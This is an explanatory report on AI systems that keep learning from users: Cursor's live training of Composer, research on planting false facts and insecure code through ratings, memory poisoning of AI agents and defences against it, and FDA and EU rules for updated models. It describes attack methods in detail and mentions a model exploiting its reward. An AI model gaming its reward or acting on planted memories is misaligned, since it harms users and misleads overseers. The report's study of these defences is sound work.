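Users can't penalise a fault they haven't noticed. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but lets an attacker read the customer database. The tests pass, the user moves on to the next feature, and Cursor records a success. If someone discovers the flaw three months later, Cursor could already have released more than 400 newer versions.

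Training on how much code users keep can make this worse, because people don't remove flaws they haven't noticed. If users keep 90% of short patches that skip a safety check and 88% of longer patches that include it, training favours skipping the check.

Measuring again after several months would catch some of these faults, but by then Cursor would have long since replaced the model. This late feedback is more useful in a reference set, because a test case doesn't have to come from the current model. For example, Cursor's code-review agent, Bugbot, learns rules from people's reactions, replies and review comments. When a reviewer points out something that Bugbot missed, the correction can become a test case, according to Arize's *Inside Cursor's agent factory*. People have to sort the comments first, because some are about real errors and others are about style.

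An operator could also run security scanners on code written by each candidate model before releasing the model. The scanners would miss some flaws, but their results would not depend on whether users were satisfied.

### Deliberate manipulation

Jackson and colleagues discuss how the model exploited its reward but not how people might manipulate the model. For instance, someone could try to make Composer favour a software library by using Composer from many accounts and responding well only when it chose that library.

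Such an attacker has less control than a spammer has over a spam filter, because the spammer writes the training example. In on-policy training, the model writes the response that training reinforces, and the attacker supplies only the request, the surrounding code and the reaction. Composer would have to choose the library some of the time before anyone could reward it for doing so, although the attacker could make this more likely by mentioning the library in the request.

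The volume of legitimate use protects common tasks, because an attacker sending four million requests a day in 2025 would have supplied only about one per cent of Tab's total. Unusual tasks are more exposed, as rare words were in SpamBayes. If 200 real sessions a day involved an obscure library, 200 fake ones would supply half the signal about it, and the reference set might contain no task that used it. Limiting each account's influence would make the attack harder, but Cursor has not said whether it does this.

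It is also unclear how much a single update can change the model. Composer 2's simulated training includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which discourages but does not prevent large changes in the model's output probabilities. Cassano said each step of the live training has to be very large. Cursor has not disclosed whether live training uses the same penalty.

Because the cycle takes about five hours, an attack could change the model's behaviour for users the same day. Recovery might be simpler than in a system that retrains nightly on stored data, because strict on-policy training uses each batch for only one update. Rolling back to a clean checkpoint would therefore remove the damage, if engineers could tell which checkpoint was clean. The published description of the cycle does not mention rollback.

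### What Cursor and other companies disclose

Cursor's later announcements say less about training on live use than the March 2026 description did.

| System | Learning from use | Safeguards described |
|---|---|---|
| Tab, 2025 | Accepted and rejected suggestions, within hours | None beyond the design of the reward |
| Composer 1.5, March 2026 | Edits and users' responses, about every five hours | Tests before release, A/B tests, monitoring of the editing rate |
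| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | Not stated | Agents that look for reward hacking in simulated tasks |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with agents | Unspecified cybersecurity safeguards |

Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit trained Grok 4.5 on a stored archive, which leaves more time to inspect the data than a five-hour cycle does. The announcement does not describe any such inspection or say whether the model also learns from live use after release.

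Other companies' disclosures vary just as much. Thakkar had to reverse-engineer Copilot's filter. OpenAI's fullest account of its release checks covers the GPT-4o updates, and the company published it only after those checks had failed. That account does not cover the GPT-5 router, which OpenAI trains continuously.

In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain considered Cursor's approach unusual because most language model providers trained on fixed datasets or paid labels and released a new version every few months. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for Composer's training, thinks other application companies should also train models on how people use their products.

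## Language models that learn from what users tell them

Cursor's models learn from what programmers do with code. An assistant could also learn facts from what people tell it, such as a university's new enrolment deadline. That would keep it up to date without full retraining, but any user could try to teach it something false, as hostile users may have done with Tay.

### Weights and stored memory

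An assistant that learns from its users can store a claim in its weights, which are the model's parameters, or in a separate memory. The operator puts a claim in the weights by training the model on it. The claim can then affect any later answer, and the model contains no record of it that anyone could read or delete. The assistant puts a claim in memory by saving a note. When a related question comes up, software finds the note and gives it to the model with the question.

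Suppose someone teaches a university's assistant that the deadline is 1 August when it is really 1 July. If the date is stored in a note, staff can find and delete it. If it is in the weights, they have to train the model on the correct date and hope that this fixes every answer that depends on it, or roll back to an earlier checkpoint and lose everything true the model has learned since. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) therefore recommends using a separate store to look up facts that change often, need a traceable source or may have to be removed, and reserving the weights for stable facts that the assistant uses constantly. Both designs need some way to decide which claims to accept.

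### False facts planted through ratings

Users' ratings made GPT-4o more flattering without anyone intending it. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's ratings can also plant specific false facts in a model. Their attacker can write prompts and rate replies but can't write the replies or access the training data. The attacker must therefore get the model to produce the false statement some of the time and then rate those replies highly.

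The researchers mixed 200 poisoned ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the result. One false fact described an animal that doesn't exist. The model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% with a refined version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a reference set of general questions would not have revealed the problem.

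The attack still worked even when diluted with many honest ratings. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this happened because the poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while the honest ones concern other subjects and do little to push it back. Rare words in SpamBayes were vulnerable for a similar reason.

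The multiple-choice results overstate what users would see. When the researchers asked open questions, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news, even after training on 5,000 ratings, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. After only 200 poisoned ratings, the model included a known security flaw in 60% of its open-ended solutions, perhaps because it could already write the flawed code and training only had to make that more likely. A different training method weakened the attack on the invented animal, and the model then gave false answers to about 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open ones.

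With a cap of ten ratings per user, like the one for spam reports, an attacker would still need only 20 accounts to supply 200 ratings. Hillel and colleagues tested only open models, so they could not measure any filtering that commercial operators do before training.

### Learning methods that look for surprise

A model that trains on a stream of new material tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Two methods from 2025 try to prevent this. Both train adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, instead of changing all of the original model's parameters.

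SuRe, which Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, introduced, mixes old examples into each round of new training. It has room to store only 2% of the data, so it keeps the examples that surprise the model most, meaning those to which the model gives the lowest probability. The researchers expected these to be the hardest to learn and the easiest to forget. SuRe also uses two adapters. The fast one trains on each batch, and after every step the slow one moves a little towards it:

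new slow adapter = *β* × old slow adapter + (1 − *β*) × fast adapter

With *β* at 0.995, the slow adapter moves 0.5% of the way at each step, so a change has to last for many steps to have much effect. The model answers using only the slow adapter. SuRe beat earlier methods by up to 5 percentage points on a long series of text tasks. The averaging also slows how quickly the model learns a lie, but as with other update limits, the model will still learn a lie that keeps appearing.

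STABLE, from Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, tests each update before merging it into the model. It measures how much the update makes the model forget, *f*, and accepts the update if *f* is no greater than a fixed budget, *ε*. Otherwise, it searches for the largest fraction *α* of the update that satisfies

*f*(*α* × update) ≤ *ε*

STABLE rejects the update if even the smallest permitted fraction exceeds the budget. One version of *f* measures the drop in accuracy on questions about earlier updates, with a budget of 7 percentage points. The others measure the model's loss of confidence in its answers and the change in its output probabilities. In runs of eight successive updates, the model learned most with the accuracy version. Hoy and Celik evaluated each version twice and reported the better result, so the results may be somewhat flattering.

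SuRe selects for novelty and STABLE for limited forgetting. Neither checks whether the new material is true.

### A stream of true and false claims

Metales and Grabenheinrich built a test to see what such methods learn when some of the material is false. They used three small open models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. Most results come from the smallest model.

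The stream contained 400 true facts, such as birthplaces and professions, about 120 invented people, so no model could have learned them beforehand. In the main setting, the researchers added 171 lies, which made up 30% of the claims. Half of the lies contradicted real facts the model had already learned, and half gave false details about the invented people. Some tests also included 100 legitimate updates, in which a fact the model had already learned had supposedly changed. Each claim appeared twice, and the software processed the stream in chunks of 16.

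The researchers could switch four checks on or off. To see how they work, suppose a user claims that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. When asked where the tower is, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Rome" 0.1%, each of which is a single token.

The first check measures surprise, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the claim's *n* answer tokens:

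*s* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

The system considers learning a claim only if *s* is above 1. For "Rome", *s* is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, so the claim goes on to the next check. For "Paris", *s* is about 0.1, so the system would skip that claim because the model already gives it a high probability.

Next, the conflict check compares the claim with the answer that the original model would have given before it learned anything from users:

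*g* = *s*(claim) − *s*(original model's own answer)

If *g* is 6 or more, the system holds the claim back for review. A *g* of 6 means the claim is about 400 times less likely per token than the model's own answer. In the example, *g* is 6.9 − 0.1 = 6.8, so the system holds back "Rome". In an early trial, the researchers used the current model's answer instead, and the check held back 46% of true claims because recent learning had made the model overconfident.

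Suppose the operator has switched off the conflict check. The claim then goes to a verifier, a separate program that labels it "true" or "false". If a trusted source covers the subject, the verifier also receives a sentence from that source. A verifier that is right 90% of the time approves one lie in ten, and we assume this claim is one of those it approves.

The system then trains a candidate adapter on the approved claims in the chunk and runs a regression test on facts the model knew before. For each fact, it measures how much the model's preference for the true answer over a false one has fallen. If *D* is the total fall over *n* facts, the test calculates

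*Λ* = (*δ* / *σ*²) × (*D* − *n* × (*μ* + *δ* / 2))

Here *μ* is an average fall at the high end of the normal range for training on true claims, *δ* is the extra fall that would count as harm, and *σ*² is the variance of the falls. The researchers set *μ* to 0.446 and *δ* to 0.203. The test adds 25 facts at a time, up to 200. If *Λ* reaches 2.77, the system restores the adapter to its previous state, and if *Λ* falls to −1.56, it commits the new state. If *Λ* has reached neither threshold by the last fact, the system restores the previous state when *Λ* is above 0.

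With a variance of 1, an average fall of 0.649 (*μ* + *δ*) would trigger a rollback after 150 facts. But learning the lie that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome hardly affects the model's answer about who wrote *Hamlet*. If the average fall stays at 0.446, *Λ* is about −2.1 after 100 facts, and the system commits the update.

### What each check stopped

When surprise was the only check, the model absorbed 99–100% of the lies about known facts and 68–86% of the lies about invented people. A lie counted as absorbed if the trained model ranked it above the truth or, for an invented person, above every other possible answer. Checking for surprise does not protect against lies about known facts, because the more strongly the model predicts the truth, the more surprising the lie is.

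However, selecting claims at random was nearly as bad. With the same number of claims per chunk, the model trained on about 255 lies per 1,000 claims under either method. It absorbed 89% of the lies about known facts when claims were selected at random, and 99.5% when they were selected for surprise. Most of the harm therefore came from training on unchecked claims, and selecting for surprise made it somewhat worse.

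The model also learned the lies less thoroughly than those figures suggest. It stated 98% of the lies about known facts when the researchers repeated the original prompt, but at most 37% when they reworded it.

A perfect verifier removed the lies and let the model learn 86% of the new facts, compared with only 17% for a simplified version of STABLE's gate. With an imperfect verifier, the model learned almost every lie the verifier approved and very few others. The table shows the results for simulated verifiers with and without the regression test.

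| Verifier's accuracy | Lies among learned claims, no test | Lies among learned claims, with test | New facts learned, no test | New facts learned, with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22.2% | 22.0% | 60% | 46% |
| 70% | 15.3% | 14.7% | 67% | 40% |
| 80% | 9.8% | 10.2% | 71% | 63% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 80% | 79% |

The figures for lies in the second column are close to what simple arithmetic predicts. Given 300 lies and 700 true claims, a verifier that is right 60% of the time approves 120 lies and 420 true claims, so 22% of the claims it approves are false.

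The regression test slowed learning without filtering out lies. When it rolled back a chunk, it discarded the true claims along with the false ones. Metales and Grabenheinrich had designed it as their main safeguard and called the result a disappointment. It failed because the harm fell outside the test set, which is much the same reason that RONI missed focused attacks on spam filters. A test on facts closely related to each new claim might do better, but the researchers did not try one.

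### Why the conflict check could not recognise news

The conflict check can run without a verifier, and when used with one, it reduced the verifier's load by 43%. It held back 76% of lies about known facts but also 27% of true new facts. It did not help against lies about invented people, because the model had no earlier answers that those lies could contradict.

The check's most serious weakness was that it barely distinguished lies from legitimate updates. When a country elects a new prime minister, the true name conflicts with the model's old answer just as a false name would. The gap *g* separated lies from updates with an AUC of 0.53, which is the probability that a randomly chosen lie has a larger gap than a randomly chosen update. Guessing would give 0.5. The check held back 77% of the lies and 75% of the updates.

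The model's confidence in its own answer, which doesn't depend on the claim, separated lies about known facts from true new facts about as well as the gap did. This suggests that the check mostly detects whether a claim concerns something the model has already learned. An attacker with a copy of the model can also calculate the gap in advance and submit only lies whose gap is below the limit, as it was for about 23% of the lies about known facts.

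### Sending conflicting claims to trusted sources

Metales and Grabenheinrich added an evidence route to recover the updates. If the conflict check holds back a claim that also appears in a trusted source, the system learns the claim without sending it to the verifier. The table shows the results when sources covered half the claims and the verifier was right 90% of the time.

| Checks after surprise | Updates learned | New facts learned | Lies about known facts absorbed | Lies per 1,000 learned claims |
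|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 90% | 81% | 18% | 44 |
| Verifier and conflict check | 24% | 60% | 7% | 32 |
| Verifier, conflict check and evidence route | 62% | 72% | 9% | 24 |

With sources for every claim, the full system learned 98% of the updates. No lie came through the evidence route, but this followed from the researchers' assumption that no trusted source would support a lie.

They then dropped that assumption. When an attacker planted matching sources for 10% of the lies about known facts, the full system learned 35 lies per 1,000 claims. At 30%, it learned 65, compared with 41 for the verifier alone, because the planted sources let lies bypass the verifier. When 30% of the sources for updates were outdated and still gave the old answer, the share of updates learned fell from 63% to 48%.

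Removing the evidence route would not be a good solution either, because real verifiers reject too many true claims. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash approved only about 1% of the lies, but it also rejected almost every true claim without a source, so the model learned just 51% of the new facts. Two other language models, phi4 and Llama 3.2, accepted only 30% and 40% of the legitimate updates with a source, even though they were told that the source was correct. With phi4 as verifier, the conflict check and evidence route together raised the share of updates learned from 19% to 47% and cut lies from 23 to 9 per 1,000 learned claims.

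These experiments could run on a laptop. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, and every claim was a single short fact. Users of a real assistant also give opinions, instructions and long explanations in which a false statement may be hard to isolate. Nobody has shown that the figures hold for a large commercial model. The difficulty with updates probably doesn't depend on size, though, because making a model larger doesn't help it predict a particular election result.

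The remaining gap is in handling true claims that have no supporting source and concern something the model has never encountered. Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest keeping such claims in an erasable memory, with a record of where they came from, until enough independent sources confirm them. The confirmed claims would then be trained into the model's weights.

### Poisoned notes in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can act, for example by sending email or running programs. Many agents save notes about their users and past tasks, and they read web pages and documents that strangers wrote. If an agent saves a false statement from a page or document, the note can change what the agent does weeks later, after the original is gone.

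An attacker may not need a document to plant lasting malicious records. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MINJA, a 2025 attack that did so using only ordinary queries.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 attacks hidden in material such as emails and web pages. OpenClaw saved the malicious content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. When a later session covered the same subject, the saved content affected OpenClaw's response in 17% of cases and Hermes's in 65%. Averaged over the types of attack, about 5% of attempts against OpenClaw and 43% of those against Hermes succeeded at both stages.

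Both agents used the same language model, so the difference came from how they handled memory. Hermes saves more freely than OpenClaw and loads its saved notes at the start of every session, which helps it remember useful things but also makes it easier to poison. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model requests it.

Filters that look for hidden instructions helped only partly. The best of four caught 68% of the attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 43% of those that resembled ordinary facts or records of past work. For instance, a document might state that re-entering a password on a certain website is standard procedure. This statement contains no command, so a filter has little to detect. Dash and colleagues recommend recording the source of each note and quarantining notes from untrusted sources.

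### Quarantine for doubtful claims

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a quarantine, or staging buffer for memory, built for assistants that learn their users' preferences. For example, an assistant may have recorded that a user likes detailed technical answers when a new message says they now want short ones without code. The user may have changed jobs, may want brevity only for one meeting, or may have pasted text that an attacker wrote.

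CAPTURE can keep the old preference, add the new one, limit it to one context, replace the old one, quarantine the claim or ask the user. Software saves a quarantined claim but doesn't let the model read it. The claim's weight falls with time:

weight = e^(−0.135 × days)

After 14 days the weight is about 0.15, and the software deletes the claim unless further evidence has supported it. Repetition alone would be poor evidence, because in tests by Dash and colleagues, attackers who repeated a false message got it into Hermes's memory 85% of the time.

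Hossain and colleagues also proved a limit on simpler rules, which look only at where a claim came from and how recently something confirmed the old preference. Against the most capable attacker they allow for,

share of false claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − *δ*

In this formula, *δ* measures the difference between attacks and genuine changes in the information available to the rule, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If *δ* is 0.1, a rule that accepts only 10% of false claims must reject at least 80% of genuine changes. The conflict check in the previous experiments had a similar problem. It let through 23% of lies and held back 75% of updates, which add up to 98%.

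CAPTURE does better by using the whole conversation history and asking questions to get new information. The table compares it with two simpler methods on 480 simulated conversations.

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine changes followed |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the most recent statement | 52% | 86% |
| Accept only what arrives through the user | 20% | 74% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% |

Trusting only the user failed most often when the user had pasted an attacker's text into the conversation. Of those attacks, 44% succeeded, compared with 17.5% against CAPTURE. But an attacker who had CAPTURE's published parameters and could test many wordings succeeded against it 25% of the time, about as often as against the simpler source rule (22%). CAPTURE still followed more genuine changes. It asked a question in about 8% of interactions and added roughly 0.6 seconds to each turn.

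### Source labels and expiry dates

Asking about every doubtful claim would annoy users, so it matters how often an assistant has to ask. Motwani (2026) measured this in *Ask, Forget, Repair* with six language models acting as a simulated office assistant. Over 60 sessions, the assistant read documents containing both real and planted details, such as a supplier's bank account, and later handled requests that depended on those details.

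In one condition, software labelled each memory as trusted or untrusted and showed the label to the model. In another, the software also enforced the labels by blocking an untrusted memory from triggering a payment or data transfer unless the user confirmed it, after which it counted as the user's own statement. In both conditions, untrusted memories expired after 20 sessions. The table gives the share of planted items that later led to a wrong action.

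| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were enough for four of the models, but an operator who relies on them has to test each new model. Enforcement is an output limit, so it works whatever the model does with the label. Its weak point is the person who confirms requests. The attacks that still succeeded with Llama all went through a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. When that user approved half of the bad requests, Llama's attack success rate rose to 15%.

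Without attacks, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user from between 89% and 100%, depending on the model, to 86% for every model. Each outside fact required one question or confirmation, only the first time an action depended on it. The number of questions and confirmations therefore depends on how many outside facts an assistant uses, not on how many requests it handles. The burden on real users might be greater, because the simulated user always knew the right answer.

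Showing labels without enforcing them caused more problems for the cautious models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, completed only 75% of requests unaided. The software sometimes merged a user's answer with an untrusted note on the same subject and labelled the result untrusted, so the model asked the same question again. Some real details also expired before anyone needed them. With enforcement, models could not find the detail they needed in up to 7% of requests, although some models had never saved it.

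The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a similar system that fixes a memory's authority according to its origin when the agent saves it. In tests, none of 1,152 attacks copied from earlier research led to a forbidden action, compared with 38% against an undefended agent. But the system is designed to block only consequential actions, so a poisoned memory could still bias what the agent tells its user.

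### Inspecting and deleting memories

Hossain and colleagues designed CAPTURE so that users can see, correct and delete everything it has saved about them. This helps only if users recognise false entries, and if deleting an entry also removes whatever the agent derived from it. In Motwani's tests without source labels, trying to retract the malicious documents left 67% to 93% of the planted items in place, because the agent's notes did not record where those items came from. With labels, retraction removed all the planted items, but Motwani did not measure how many legitimate memories it also removed.

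Some systems keep old facts but mark them as no longer valid, so that operators can check what information an agent had at a given time. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five products that developers use to give agents memory. They stored an old policy, such as one allowing a single reviewer to approve a software release, together with the stricter policy that replaced it.

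Graphiti returned the cancelled policy by default and ranked it above the current one. Mem0 did the same when the researchers changed one setting. In 43% of 1,620 trials with these two products, agents took the action that the new policy forbade. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts reduced this only to 37%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was out of date. Filtering out cancelled records before they reached the model reduced it to zero.

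A filter can exclude cancelled information only if it is reliably marked as cancelled. Zep records cancellations internally but doesn't pass them on to the application. When the researchers supplied the policy change as ordinary text, cognee, LangMem and mem0 kept both policies in all nine scenarios without marking the old one as cancelled.

Shen and colleagues built a guard that looks for contradictory records and withholds the older one. An early version guessed which was older from the order of the search results. With a product that supplied no dates, it withheld the current policy and let the cancelled one through, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%. When the revised guard can't determine which record is newer, it shows the agent both and reports the conflict.

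## Medical device and EU rules for systems that change after approval

Most of the operators described so far chose their own safeguards and could change a live model at any time. Companies that sell medical devices in the United States have less freedom, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally reviews evidence about AI devices before they go on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same.

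Learning undermines that expectation. Suppose the FDA authorises software that reads X-rays because it did well on 5,000 test images. If the software then retrains on new images, its parameters change, and the test results are for a version that nobody uses any more. The FDA could review every new version, but that would delay improvements, and some makers might keep an outdated model in service to avoid the work. US and EU law both offer a compromise in which the maker describes its planned changes in advance, and the initial assessment covers those changes as well as the product.

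### The FDA's change control plans

The maker of an authorised device usually has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan removes that requirement for the changes it lists. Congress provided the legal basis for these plans in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA officials explained in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, that the section applies to every type of device and that plans are optional.

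The FDA (2024) issued detailed guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends the same three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the maker expects from it. It also says how often updates will happen, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every device will receive the same update or each hospital its own.
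2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it.
3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

The third part addresses the kind of failure OpenAI had with GPT-4o, when changes that had each looked beneficial caused harm in combination. The protocol should also include tests of the device after each change and after all of them.

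Section 515C is legally binding, unlike the guidance, which is advice. If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA may seize it or seek an injunction.

A plan can cover software that updates itself without human review, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The agency says it will consider such plans and suggests that makers set boundaries for automatic updates. It does not specify the boundaries, and advises makers to discuss them with its reviewers first.

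### Retraining software that checks feeding tubes

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that examines chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. If a tube is probably in the wrong place, the software flags the X-ray so that a radiologist can look at it sooner. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to detect more misplaced tubes and make it work with additional X-ray machines. The FDA leaves the performance figures blank, so suppose that the original device detects 85% of misplaced tubes and that the plan sets a target of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above 85%.

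The maker can retrain only on data that fits the plan, such as X-rays from the intended kinds of patient and machine. It has to keep the test images away from the model's developers, and those images should generally come from different hospitals than the training images. The protocol also specifies how radiologists decide the correct answer for each image. The plan should also address data poisoning, because the FDA asks what controls would stop someone from adding or deleting data to manipulate the model.

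The test set must be large enough to show an improvement reliably. If it contains 400 misplaced tubes and the new version detects 360, the version's estimated sensitivity is 90%, give or take about three percentage points, which meets the target. With only 100 misplaced tubes, the margin is about six points, so the same 90% would not reliably show an improvement. If one X-ray in 20 shows a misplaced tube, the maker needs about 8,000 X-rays to find 400. Collecting and labelling that many takes far longer than Cursor's five-hour retraining cycle.

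A model could achieve this gain by flagging almost every X-ray, so the plan also needs a limit on false alarms. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original device. Suppose the plan allowed the share of correctly placed tubes that the software wrongly flags to rise by up to two percentage points per update. If the maker compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates could raise that share by 20 points. A comparison with the original would block the second two-point rise. The intrusion detectors defeated by slow poisoning had no such fixed baseline.

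If the update fails a test, the maker has to record the failure and withhold the update. The maker may retest it if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as corrupted image files. Repeated testing makes it more likely that a useless update will pass by luck. If the chance is 5% on each attempt, the chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts is about 40%. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent bias when they reuse test data, but lets them choose the method.

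The table shows how these rules apply to different changes. The fourth row adapts an FDA example about ventilator software.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The retrained model meets every target | The maker can release it without a new submission |
| The software works equally well with a new X-ray machine that meets the plan's terms | The maker can release it without a new submission |
| The retrained model misses a target | The maker withholds it |
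| The maker has to determine the correct answers by a method that is not in the protocol | The maker needs a new submission |
| The software also learns to detect collapsed lungs, with equal accuracy | The maker needs a new submission |

The targets apply to average performance, not to individual patients. An updated version could detect 90 of 100 misplaced tubes, the same number as the old version, but miss ten that the old one flagged. An output limit, by contrast, restricts every output. The FDA asks makers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data through an updated model and report clinically meaningful differences. It also asks whether they have criteria or a plan for rollback, "if applicable".

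### Few devices have plans

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the researchers also looked for four elements: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. They found all four for 72% of the plans. Because the study examined public reporting, some of the missing elements may be in the confidential documents that the FDA reviewed.

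Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and say that the barriers remain unidentified. But many makers may have no significant changes planned, and a count of plans can't distinguish between these explanations.

There is little evidence that any authorised device learns continuously. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change during use. The four elements Dabek and colleagues checked don't show whether any device authorised since then updates itself.

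One well-documented case is a reviewed update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the developers retrained it under a plan the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for particular patient groups. The model stays fixed between updates, so this is learning in production with a long staging period.

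### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many industries but applies its most detailed requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI for certain listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring. Spam filters and coding assistants would not normally be in this class.

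Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or market them under their own name, must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and take appropriate measures against any loops that remain. For example, an employer that uses hiring software could offer 5% of its interviews to applicants chosen at random, so that the next model can learn from people the current one would reject. The Act prescribes no particular method and sets no numerical limit on bias. Article 15(5) requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

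Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the EU AI Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

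Under these rules, the maker of the feeding-tube software could retrain it within documented limits without a new assessment. Teaching it to detect collapsed lungs would change its purpose and require one. Unplanned retraining that affected neither compliance nor purpose would not count as a substantial modification either, but the maker would need evidence that both were unaffected.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies a gap in the exception: the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give. A provider could specify the data, tests and performance limits, as in an FDA plan, or could write that "accuracy may vary as the system learns", which would cover almost anything. The article calls the FDA plan the most developed external model for filling this gap. It also warns that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in EU medical device law, so a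 maker may have to judge the same update by two standards.

### When the EU rules apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

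The regulation that delayed parts of the Act did not explicitly postpone the part containing Article 43. But it did postpone the provider's duty to complete a conformity assessment, so in practice reassessment also starts on the later dates.

A main reason for the delay was late technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after release. There is therefore no record yet of how Article 15(4) works in practice.

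Systems on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as their design does not change significantly. The regulation's explanatory text does not specify whether retraining counts as a change of design. If it does, a system that keeps learning could soon lose the exemption. Otherwise, a provider could release a system shortly before that date and let it learn for years without complying with Article 15(4).

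### Accountability and its costs

The main argument for these rules is that they make someone responsible for what a system learns. The maker must state in advance what may change and what counts as failure, which makes it harder to lower the standard after seeing disappointing results. It must also keep records linking each version to its data and tests. Under an FDA plan, the maker may not release a version that misses a required target, even if it does well on other measures.

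A plan would have blocked OpenAI's mistaken GPT-4o release only if the plan had included a test for sycophancy or given a veto to the testers who felt uneasy about the model.

Critics can object that a plan blocks useful adaptation because it covers only changes the maker anticipated before selling the device. In an FDA example, a company retrains software that detects when intensive-care patients become unstable, and finds that the new model can also predict instability before it begins. The company needs a new submission before it can offer this function, even though earlier warnings might help patients.

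The reply is that nobody had agreed how to test those predictions. A model that detects crises well might also predict many that never happen, and staff might start to ignore its alarms. The plan does not add the review delay either, since a device without a plan would generally face the same review. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from an American surgeons' society, argues that plans reduce delay and warns that without well-designed ones, reviews could hold up beneficial improvements.

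This answers the objection to plans better than it answers the objection to prior review. Keeping a device unchanged is not always safe, because hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients over time. A plan can specify that drift triggers retraining, but about 95% of the devices in the study by Dabek and colleagues had no plan. The FDA has also refused to grant a review exemption to software that helps find abnormalities in medical images, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*.

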